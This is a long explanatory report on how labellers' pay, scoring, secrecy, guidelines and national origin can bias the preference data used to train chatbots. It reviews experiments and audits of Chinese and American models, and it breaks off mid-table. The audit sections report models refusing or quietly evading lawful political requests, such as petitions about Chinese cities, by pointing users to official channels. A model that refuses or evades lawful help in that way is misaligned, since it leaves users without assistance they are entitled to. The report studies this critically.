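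Labellers who are scored against the majority can match it only if they can tell which answer the others prefer, which the workers' guides make easier. They may guess wrongly. If most labellers privately prefer a frank answer about a president but each assumes the others will choose the evasive one, majority scoring can make the evasive answer win without government pressure.

Vague rules also force workers to guess, according to a survey of data workers in the United States. For the report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 people and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. Only 14% of respondents said that the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Platforms or employers had suspended 31% of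 respondents, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension.

A former worker on Outlier, a platform that trains chatbots, told researchers that managers treated subjective projects as objective. She was an expert in business, but a reviewer without that expertise marked her work down. Managers told workers in her position to raise their average score by doing more good work, because appeals took too much labour. A labeller who hears this has little reason to defend an unusual judgement, even if she is right.

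The American figures may overstate these problems. The organisers circulated the survey on social media and through worker networks, which probably reached many people with complaints, and a union has an interest in publicising poor conditions. The report, released on 30 September 2025 (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025), also contains small errors, such as calling 31% "nearly a quarter". But it covers chatbot work directly, and its accounts of scoring and suspension resemble those from Venezuela.

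### Secrecy and objections

Workers are well placed to notice when a guideline doesn't fit their own language or country, but secrecy makes it harder for them to say so. In Buenos Aires, a client asked labellers to photograph their own and their relatives' identity documents to train software that detects forgeries. Some were uneasy, and managers had to reassure them without revealing much about the client's plans, because the company had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Many Venezuelan workers signed contracts and secrecy agreements in English, which they could only partly read.

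Even a worker who understands the project may have nobody to tell about a problem. At the Buenos Aires company, complaints passed through managers and rarely reached the client. Juan, whose platform closed his account without explanation, said that people who asked questions in its official chat group got banned. Anna, an intern at the Sofia company, thought clients preferred a supplier that "doesn't ask too many questions". Clickrating was an exception, because its interface had room for comments.

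If nobody passes on objections, a faulty guideline can stay in use and affect every label. Non-disclosure agreements also limit what outsiders learn. Miceli's teams signed them to enter the labelling companies, and had to leave the clients' names and some of the instructions out of the published studies. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project Miceli leads, data workers investigate their own workplaces and publish the results. Their accounts can describe practices that a visitor would miss, but the contributors are not a random sample of labellers.

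The events before Sama's 2026 redundancies in Nairobi show why labellers might fear losing their jobs if they speak out. That February, workers there told journalists that they had to watch private footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, some of it sexual. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months later, according to a BBC report cited in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Sama then gave redundancy notices to 1,108 workers, most of whom worked on that contract.

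Labellers elsewhere may believe that Meta ended the contract because of the complaints. The timing doesn't prove this, but the belief alone could discourage them from objecting to a guideline.

Sama's record on working conditions is disputed. Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* quotes a company statement that staff received living wages, full medical benefits and counselling. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Time magazine had earlier reported that Sama paid some Kenyans as little as $1.32 an hour after tax to review violent and sexual text for OpenAI. Both accounts may be accurate, since they concern different years and projects. Neither shows whether conditions at Sama affected how workers labelled data.

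Distressing material can also affect who does the labelling. In the American survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their jobs if they refused to sign. People who find sexual or violent text unbearable, whether because of religion or past trauma, are likely to avoid these tasks or leave. The labels on such text would then come from people who tolerate it better, which could bias the labels even if everyone answers honestly.

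### Time pressure

Among the American respondents, 69% had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short for accurate work. One worker who checks facts all day has five minutes per task. The former Outlier worker described tasks in which she had five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback.

Labellers can also lose pay by working slowly. A worker at the labelling company Telus said that when a task with a five-minute limit took her ten minutes, she was paid for five. At $14 an hour, a wage another Telus worker reported, she would effectively earn $7 an hour on such a task.

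A labeller with five minutes cannot check every claim in a long answer, so she may judge it by its length, layout or confident tone. PRISM's participants gave higher scores to longer answers and numbered lists. Time pressure might strengthen this preference, but PRISM did not vary how much time participants had, and the American survey did not measure which answers hurried workers chose.

Time pressure could also give a labeller's surroundings more influence. A labeller who has five minutes instead of an hour to compare two accounts of a foreign election may not look up the results. She may instead choose the account that matches what she has heard on the news, which differs between countries.

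Google may have increased this risk by changing its instructions to raters. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it used to encourage them to skip specialised answers if they lacked the necessary expertise, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater without medical training might then reward a clear explanation of a treatment without noticing that the dose is wrong.

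### xAI's instructions on politics

Most of the guidelines in Miceli's studies served commercial purposes. The best-known example of politically directed guidelines comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose "AI tutors" train its chatbot Grok. A Business Insider investigation, summarised by CBS News, found that xAI had instructed tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The company's onboarding documents said that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and should not claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

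Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, citing Business Insider, reports that xAI told reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. xAI does not seem to have responded publicly about these instructions. Musk has argued more generally that political correctness has corrupted other companies' models, and said that xAI aims for "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not".

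Many developers would accept the rule against false balance, but tutors could still introduce bias by examining some subjects more closely than others. Suppose 20% of Grok's answers about socialism and 20% of its answers about nationalism contain a mistake. If tutors check the answers about socialism more closely, they might find 80% of the mistakes there but only 40% of those in the answers about nationalism. They would then mark down 16% of the answers about socialism and 8% of those about nationalism. Training would penalise answers about socialism twice as often, even though every correction was accurate.

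The rule also leaves tutors to judge whether both sides have merit. Unlike a Venezuelan labeller who has never heard the client's name, tutors know they work for Musk, who often states his political opinions in public. A tutor who worries about her job can easily guess which answer he would prefer, even where the documents do not specify one.

Tutors had some reason to worry. In September 2025, xAI dismissed about 500 people, a third of its data annotation team, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025), citing Business Insider. The company said it wanted fewer generalists and more specialists, and nothing in the article suggests that it chose people by their politics. Still, the change probably altered the mix of people whose judgements shape Grok.

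The published accounts describe xAI's documents but not the tutors' labels, so they do not show how closely tutors followed the instructions or how much their labels changed Grok, which xAI can also steer in other ways.

### The case for guidelines

Guidelines make labels more consistent. Eva, the founder of the Sofia company, said most labelling problems come from people interpreting the same thing differently, not from laziness. Labellers often wanted instructions too. The petrol-station team found their freedom stressful, and several people at both companies said clear guidelines and fewer categories made their work easier.

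Guidelines can also limit the effect of labellers' prejudice. A labeller who dislikes migrants might mark an insult against them as acceptable. If the rules list nationality as a protected characteristic, a reviewer has grounds to overturn her label, whatever the reviewer's own politics. In D3, the 21-country study of offensive comments, giving people a definition narrowed the differences between regions.

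However, a faulty rule can do more damage than a prejudiced minority. A majority vote will still identify an antisemitic cartoon as racist if three labellers in ten think it is harmless, but it cannot correct the mistake if all ten are following guidelines that don't count the cartoon as racist.

One advantage of a written rule is that its author can correct it. Miceli and Posada describe a street-scene labelling task whose instructions at first covered pedestrians sitting on the ground but not those lying down. The client later added a label for them. The client would have found this gap much harder to notice and fix if it had existed only in individual labellers' habits.

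Miceli and colleagues want clients and labelling companies to record who chose the categories, who settled disagreements and whose product the labels serve. They do not propose abandoning guidelines. Miceli and Posada add that clients should invite workers to question the instructions. Both proposals would cost money, and some companies treat their instructions as trade secrets.

### Why interviews cannot give the size of the bias

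Interviews show that workers guess what clients want and fear losing their accounts, but not how many labels change as a result. A worker who follows the majority whenever she is unsure might change one label in a hundred or one in three, and she may not know how often she does it. Her changes would also make little difference to the data if most of them were to details such as the outline of a car.

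The way researchers recruited their interviewees makes the findings harder to generalise. Miceli and Posada found Venezuelan workers through online groups where labellers exchange tips, so these interviewees may know more than other labellers about matching the majority. Workers who had left the platforms because they disliked the rules may have been harder to reach.

An experiment could measure how scoring labellers against the majority affects their choices. A researcher would give all the labellers the same pairs of answers and tell a random half that their pay and future work depended on matching the majority. The other half would receive full pay whatever they chose, with only a check that they had read the answers. If a frank answer won 60% of comparisons in the second group and 52% in the first, scoring would have reduced its win rate by 8 percentage points. Including harmless pairs,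 as in the proposed experiment on visible and private choices, would show whether the effect was larger for politics. Neither Miceli's studies nor the American survey made such a comparison.

### How crises change who is available

A crisis can bias labels even if everyone answers honestly, because it changes who needs the work. Inflation in Venezuela averaged about 3,000% in 2020, and local jobs paid in a currency that lost value quickly. Every Venezuelan whom Miceli and Posada interviewed named the country's situation as the main reason for working online. One of them, Rodrigo, had left a job as an IT consultant because the platforms were the only way he could earn dollars.

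Earlier research suggests that the crisis drew many Venezuelans into this work. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) notes that a 2018 survey reached relatively few people in the region, most of them in Venezuela. It asks whether economic hardship in Argentina might also draw people into this work.

Companies sometimes deliberately choose workers who are in hardship. The Buenos Aires firm does impact sourcing, which means hiring people from poor or marginalised groups. One of its managers said the company preferred not to hire candidates who seemed able to find work elsewhere. The Sofia company worked only with refugees and migrants from the Middle East and favoured women among them. These policies may do a lot of good, but they produce a workforce unlike the surrounding population.

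Suppose a developer wants Spanish speakers to compare two answers about price controls, and 70% of Venezuelans prefer the more critical answer, compared with 50% of people elsewhere. If Venezuelans supply 10% of the labels, the critical answer wins 52% of comparisons. If a collapse in Venezuela raises their share to 60%, it wins 62%. The reward model then learns a larger gap between the two answers' scores, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind. The developer might not notice, because it would have recorded only that the labellers spoke Spanish.

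Displacement can also skew labels about a war. A company that needs Syrian Arabic speakers might find it easier to hire refugees in Europe than people in Damascus. The refugees may have been on a different side of the war from the people who stayed, so their labels, though sincere, would not reflect those people's views.

An internet shutdown would abruptly stop local labellers from working. If a government imposed one on a city during protests, a company with a deadline might send the labellers' tasks to people in other cities or abroad. People who had not seen the protests would then label answers about them. There seems to be no published study of how a shutdown changes a labelling workforce.

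Economic collapse can also make labellers more obedient, because those who stay on a platform have more to lose. To separate this from the crisis's effect on who joins the platforms, a researcher could guarantee the pay of a random half of the Venezuelan labellers. If the two halves then made different choices, fear of losing income would be the likely cause. Any remaining difference between the guaranteed group and Spanish speakers elsewhere with the same guarantee would have to come from something else, such as the Venezuelans' experience of the crisis or the kind of people it had driven to the platforms.

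## Experiments that train models on different groups' feedback

Bias in the labels affects users only if the model learns it during training. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model on labels from different groups and comparing what the copies write. Earlier studies instead compared chat models that companies had released with the versions that existed before their final training.

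### Models before and after training

In 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and others compared the political opinions of language models, before and after RLHF, with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) extended this approach to English dialects, other languages and other countries. They tested two base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and seven models that developers had built from them.

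To measure opinions, they took 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered and checked how closely each model's answers matched each country's. The table shows how much more closely Llama 2 matched Americans than people in three other countries, in percentage points:

| Compared with | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

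The base model agreed slightly more with Nigerians than with Americans, while the chat model agreed more with Americans. The other models showed similar trends. Agreement with Germans and Australians relative to Americans did not change significantly.

Human labellers can't fully explain the shift towards American opinions. Of the four finished chat models, only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preference labels. GPT-4 chose the better answers for the other three, and they shifted too. GPT-4 had learned from human feedback, so it may have passed on some labellers' preferences. But developers also trained these models to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), which may also have contributed to the shift.

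Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the gap that Ryan and colleagues found between English dialects. In their test, a model read a conversation from a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. Before fine-tuning, Mistral got about 8% right whether the players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. After one developer's supervised fine-tuning, its accuracy had risen by 29 points on American conversations, 20 on Nigerian ones and 15 on Indian ones. Preference training then changed the results far less. Someone who compared only the original model with the final one could easily have blamed the preference labels for the gap.

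Ryan and colleagues also tested a reward model on its own, the one used to train a chatbot called Starling. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score the names of 181 countries as answers. Its ranking closely matched Americans' ranking in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93 for the countries in the poll). Yet Starling itself ranked countries much as other models built on Mistral did, and its ranking had little in common with the reward model's.

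The researchers suggest that the training prompts rarely raised such questions, so the reward model's bias did not carry over to the chatbot. A reward model could therefore be biased about one president without that bias reaching users, if the chatbot's training prompts never mentioned him.

### Men's and women's ratings, and liberals' and conservatives'

A better test changes who gives the feedback and keeps the model and the training method the same. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, which Ali, Zhao and colleagues presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, did this with feedback from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant read five answers to prompts about gender and rated each answer from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Some answers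 were offensive because they came from a model without safety training. The German participants read machine translations that a native speaker had checked.

Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably refer to odds, not to points on the scale. In that case, if half the women rated an answer at or above a certain level of toxicity, about 45% of the men would too.

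The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train separate copies of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. On average, the copies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and copies trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences, which the paper describes as 3 to 5 percentage points, were statistically significant.

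This confirms that a difference between groups of labellers can affect the models trained on their feedback, which the before-and-after studies could not establish. In each comparison, the model with the better score was trained on feedback from the group that had judged the original answers more harshly. Perhaps the stricter ratings trained the models to meet a higher standard.

But "better" here means scored higher by GPT-4o-mini. Its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, but they may still reflect a view of emotional awareness closer to liberals' than to conservatives'. Conservative scorers might have preferred the model trained on conservatives' ratings.

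Ali and colleagues did not train separate models on American and German ratings. They included country in their regression but reported no result for it in the paper's main text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that labellers' gender, politics and ethnicity can affect a model, but only indirect evidence about nationality.

### What developers do with disagreement

Raters gave different scores to the same answer in 85.3% of cases. To find out how much the treatment of these disagreements matters, Ali and colleagues prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained models on each version:

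| Treatment of the ratings | Fall in toxicity compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Take the first rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only answers with full agreement | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating, rather than only the majority's, lowered toxicity by a further 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. If one rater in three finds an answer very toxic, her rating changes the average but not the majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information about safety.

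Some of the difference may be due to the amount of data. Raters agreed fully on only about 15% of answers, so the model trained on those answers probably had far fewer examples. The amount of data can't explain why majority voting did worse than averaging, since both produce at most one rating per answer.

Other technical choices mattered too. When Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimisation lowered toxicity by 0.159, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it by only 0.020. Two companies could therefore hire the same labellers and still build models that reflect those labellers' views to very different degrees. A company that recruits widely but keeps only the labels on which everyone agrees may lose most of the benefit of recruiting widely. Nvidia's filter for HelpSteer3-Preference was less strict, but it also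 removed the pairs of responses that divided labellers most.

### Chinese, Arab and Japanese labellers

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the preferences of people from particular cultures. Its dataset has 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese life, including food, manners, proverbs and things that locals take for granted. Native speakers rated answers from nine models from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted local expectations. The researchers then used the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to each question as a preference pair.

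GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers to 150 test questions per culture with answers that people had written or checked, and scored them out of 10:

| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

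Every average rose, by up to 29%, though Mistral barely improved in Japanese. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model needs some knowledge of a culture before preference labels can help. Preference training teaches a model which of its possible answers to give, and if a proverb was missing from its training data, none of its possible answers about that proverb will be good.

Only two native speakers of Chinese, two of Arabic and five of Japanese produced these labels. Nine other people rated a sample of the answers as a check, and their ratings agreed closely with the originals (0.84 to 0.92 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much higher than in studies of offensive text, probably because many of the questions have answers that most locals would recognise as right. This agreement doesn't mean that two people can represent Arab opinion on questions that divide Arabs.

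The experiment also can't separate the effect of the labellers' origin from that of the questions' subject. Guo and colleagues compared their data with general preference datasets, including Nvidia's HelpSteer3. With the same training method, their data gave the best result in 10 of 12 combinations of model and culture, but the general datasets covered other subjects. HelpSteer3's Chinese labels also came from people, yet training on them lowered the Chinese scores of three of the four models.

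In another test, the researchers trained Llama on equal numbers of pairs about local culture, foreign cultures or a mixture. The same small teams had supplied the ratings, but the scores changed with the subject, and the mixture worked best. To isolate the effect of the raters' origin, researchers would have to ask Americans to rate the same answers to the same questions about China, and train a second model on their ratings. That model would probably be less accurate about Chinese table manners, but its answers to questions of opinion are harder to predict.

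### Do opinions travel through neutral conversations?

Labellers might also pass on their country's opinions without ever discussing them. An experiment described in an unreviewed forum post tested this with PRISM, whose participants scored chatbots' answers in their own conversations. The experimenters used conversations with no set topic, rated by people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They made about 600 preference pairs from each country's scores and trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model on each country's pairs. They then compared the copies' answers to international survey questions with the answers of people in the four countries.

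If the labels had passed the raters' opinions on to the models, each model should have matched its own country best. The American and British models matched their own countries slightly better than the others, by about 0.02 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, but the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs slightly worse. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero. All four models were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion.

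The training may have affected style a little. The American model used more colons, and the British one asked more questions. But a classifier used to tell their texts apart was right only 52.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

This is a weak test because the model had only half a billion parameters and may have been barely able to process the survey questions. If so, its answers would look similar regardless of who rated its training data. The post is also inconsistent about whether the Chilean and Mexican training sets were as large as the others, and the forum automatically rejected it under a rule against work that relies on language models. At most, the experiment suggests that a few hundred labels on neutral subjects don't make a model adopt the political views common in a country. It did not test labels on political subjects, where a transfer of opinions would be much less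 surprising.

### Did African labellers teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

The best-known claim about labellers' geography concerns the word "delve", which suddenly became more common in scientific writing after ChatGPT appeared. In 2024, some people suggested that labellers in Africa were responsible. They argued that "delve" is more common in the formal English of countries such as Nigeria, so labellers there rewarded answers that contained it.

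Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested part of this explanation. They first took versions of a small Llama model from before and after preference training and asked each to continue the first halves of nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. The later version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. The two versions also differed in other training, so the comparison doesn't prove that preference labels, the most likely cause, were responsible.

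They then tested whether people prefer the words that the later model favoured. They generated many versions of the same abstracts and chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained far more of these words. Through Prolific, they recruited 400 people in poorer countries where English is official or widely used, 90% of them in Africa. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 choices. Participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

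A preference this slight can still have a large effect. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a gap of ln(52.4 / 47.6), or about 0.096, between the two scores. If RLHF ran until it had fully maximised the quantity that it pushes up, the odds of the wordier answer against the plainer one would increase by a factor of

e^(gap / β)

where β is the penalty for drifting from the starting point. With OpenAI's value of 0.02, the factor is about 120. Direct preference optimisation with a β of 0.1 would give about 2.6. Real training stops well before this limit, but the formula shows how a habit too slight for any one labeller to notice could become conspicuous in a model.

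Juzek and Ward had no comparison group in the United States or Britain, so their experiment does not show that Africans like these words more than other people do. The experiment also apparently did not test "delve" itself. Many readers now associate such words with AI, so the researchers excluded texts that contained any of the 21 best-known ones.

The claim about African labellers therefore remains a plausible guess. Testing it would require showing the same pairs, including some with "delve", to people in several countries. If Americans had no preference, detecting the 2.4-point difference reliably would take about 6,800 choices from each group. Researchers would also need to know where ChatGPT's labellers lived when it acquired the habit, which OpenAI has not fully disclosed.

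Juzek and Ward point out that the people who label a model's outputs may have different expectations from the people who use the model. A labeller may find the word "nuanced" precise and educated, while a user who sees it often may find it irritating.

### MaxMin-RLHF

If groups of labellers want different things, a developer can train a separate reward model for each. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed a way to do this without asking labellers who they are. The developer begins by choosing a number of groups and creating a reward model for each. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

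1. It assigns each labeller to the reward model that best predicts all her choices.
2. It retrains each reward model on the choices of the labellers assigned to it.

Once the groups are stable, the language model's training begins. At every round, the algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the current answers the lowest score, and trains the language model to raise that score. In symbols, it looks for the model π that maximises

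min over groups u of F_u(π) − β · (drift from the starting point)

where F_u(π) is the average score that group u's reward model gives to π's answers. The rule comes from an egalitarian principle in the theory of social choice, which judges a decision by how well it serves the person who does worst.

In their first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues simulated labellers of film reviews. 80% wanted a positive tone and did not care about length, while 20% wanted short reviews and did not care about tone. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, and MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The following scores are invented, but they show why:

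| Review | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Weighted average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and long | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Neutral and short | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Positive and short | 8 | 7 | 7.8 | 7 |

Training towards the average score favours the long review. MaxMin-RLHF favours the short, positive review because the lower of its two group scores is higher than that of any other review. Compared with the long review, the short, positive one scores 2 points lower with the majority and 5 points higher with the minority.

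Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that a single reward model must misrepresent a group by at least an amount proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the labels and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated the labellers. When two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72% of the large group's choices but only 42% of the small group's, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

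Chatbots trained by MaxMin-RLHF served the smaller group better than chatbots trained on such unequal data in all three pairs of groups tested. For one pair, the smaller group's win rate against the original model was 56% with MaxMin-RLHF, compared with 45% for the other chatbot. With only 50 test prompts, a single gap of this size could be due to chance, but the difference was in the same direction for all three pairs.

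The method has a weakness for comparisons between countries, because preference labels determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 points to every score from one group's reward model would not change the choices it predicts, but the group would then seem satisfied and the algorithm would ignore it. Developers have to put the groups' scores on a common scale before they can tell which group is worst off.

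### Protecting a preference that nobody holds

MaxMin-RLHF uses only the choices that labellers record, so it can't distinguish a minority's sincere taste from one that its members express out of fear. Suppose all the labellers of a question about a president privately give a frank answer 9 points, a partly frank one 6 and an evasive one 2. 98% of them live abroad and label sincerely. The other 2% live under the president's government, and their choices make it look as if they give the three answers 1, 5 and 8:

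| Answer | Labellers abroad (98%) | Labellers at home, as recorded (2%) | Weighted average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 9 | 1 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Partly frank | 6 | 5 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Evasive | 2 | 8 | 2.1 | 2 |

Training on the average would still favour the frank answer, because pooling limits a small group's influence. MaxMin-RLHF would favour the partly frank one, and so serve a preference that nobody holds, because it optimises for the worst-served group however small that group is.

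This would happen only if the algorithm put the frightened labellers in their own group. It sorts people by all their choices, most of which have nothing to do with politics, so it might group them by whether they prefer long or short answers instead. A developer who assigned groups by country would make the problem more likely.

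## Comparisons of finished models from different countries

Outsiders can rarely see the labels used to train a commercial chatbot or retrain it on different ones, so they usually have to question the finished product, a method called an audit. In an early example, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus and colleagues put questions from international surveys to a model built by Anthropic. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. More recent audits compare models built in different countries, and many concern Chinese politics.

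### Refusals of questions about China

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered protests, dissidents, Taiwan and other subjects that the Chinese government is known to censor, along with 30 less sensitive topics. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8%.

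The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, some of which were false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range.

Pan and Xu think companies restrict their models to comply with government rules. They found that the Chinese models refused far fewer of the 30 less sensitive questions, so weak technology or general caution is a poor explanation for the refusals. They also found that refusal rates differed much less between Chinese and English questions put to the same model than between Chinese and American models. They infer that Chinese training text can't be the whole explanation.

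The second argument is weaker than the first. A Chinese model asked a question in English has still learned from a great deal of Chinese text, which can affect its answers in English. The less sensitive questions don't rule out training text as the explanation either, because censors remove sensitive material from the Chinese internet and leave the rest.

ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study released before China's binding rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. The timing also suggests that the rules may have increased refusals, but this is only one model, and its academic origins could explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

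### Changing only the place or the activity

A Chinese model and an American one differ in size, training text, engineers and general caution, as well as in who labelled their answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, show how fragile comparisons between countries can be. They gave four Chinese and four American models 58 requests for help with political harms, such as rigging an election, and 58 requests of similar severity for help with other harms, such as hacking. The difference in refusals between the Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests. But about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a result at least that large, and the extra 18 points disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were left out.

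Pan and Xu found a much clearer gap, probably because they asked for facts about China. American companies have little reason to withhold those facts, though their models may well refuse other requests, such as helping to rig an election.

Liu and colleagues' main experiment compares each model with itself. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed one feature at a time. For example, a request about housing policy named either Nanjing and Tianjin, Berlin and Munich, or the invented towns of Maplewood and Cedarville. Some requests were for help organising other people, and others were for help with research or writing that the user would do alone. Half of all the requests supported the government's policy and half opposed it.

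The advantage of this design is clear if a refusal rate is roughly the sum of three parts:

refusal rate = model's general caution + sensitivity of the activity + effect of the place

Between two models, any of the three may differ. When one model receives the same request about Nanjing and about Berlin, the first two parts are identical and cancel out, leaving only the effect of the place. The invented towns check whether naming any place at all makes a model cautious. The results for requests in English were:

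| Models | China | Foreign country | Invented place | Organising others | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

The last two columns average over all the places. Changing a foreign city to a Chinese one raised the Chinese models' refusals by 62 percentage points. Organising affected refusals more than opposing the government did. The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise support for a government policy, but only 42% of requests for help with criticism that the user would write alone. Organising a non-political event such as a book drive raised refusals by only 8 points, so a general tendency to refuse requests about organising does not explain the difference.

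American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, perhaps because they treated organising there as dangerous for the user. Subtracting their 23-point gap from the Chinese models' 62-point gap leaves about 39 points specific to the Chinese models, but this subtraction again compares models from different countries and is less reliable than either gap alone.

In Chinese, the effect of organising was almost the same (29 points, compared with 27 in English), but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank to about 20 points. The models also evaded 23% of political requests without openly refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting these evasions as refusals widened the gap between countries, though it remained smaller than in English. An audit that searches only for apologies and phrases such as "I cannot"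 would miss many of them.

### Political figures and home countries

Models can also differ in how they describe people. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how favourable each description was, from very negative to very positive.

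Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and Russian models to people who supported Russia or the Soviet Union. American models prompted in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models prompted in Chinese, which were more favourable to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This last comparison changes both the language and the developer, so their effects can't be separated. Some of the differences may also come from the grading, because each model graded its own descriptions.

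Buyl and colleagues also found differences between models from the same country. American models differed in how they treated people with progressive values, and Chinese models divided into those with an international focus and those with a domestic one.

A developer's country is also a poor guide to where its labellers come from, as the survey of InstructGPT's labellers suggested. An audit that classes OpenAI's models as American therefore doesn't measure the effect of American labellers.

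A model's answers may not resemble public opinion in its home country either. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, told three small models to answer World Values Survey questions as various kinds of people in the United States, Poland and China. They measured how far the models' answers were from those of real people, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. None of the models scored best on its home country. Alibaba's Qwen had the worst score in the study, 0.436, when it answered as Chinese people.

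The Qwen model had only 4 billion parameters, while the American and Polish models had 12 and 11 billion, so size may explain part of its poor result. The task also tests how well a model can imitate people, not what views it offers unasked. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a Chinese model has absorbed the values of Chinese people. A company can make a model follow the government's line on Taiwan without improving its predictions of what a retired farmer in Sichuan thinks about marriage.

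### One refusal and six explanations

Liu and colleagues describe a request for help with a lawful petition. When the request named a Canadian city, Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a detailed plan. When it named Chinese cities, Kimi declined, said that citizens may express opinions in accordance with the law, and directed the user to official channels. At least six things could have caused the difference:

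| Possible cause | How it would produce the refusal |
|---|---|
| Pre-training text | The model learned from Chinese text with many official statements about lawful channels and little advice on organising petitions |
| Written rules | Guidelines told labellers to prefer answers that recommend official channels |
| Deployment filter | Software detected a Chinese city and a petition in the same request and supplied a standard reply |
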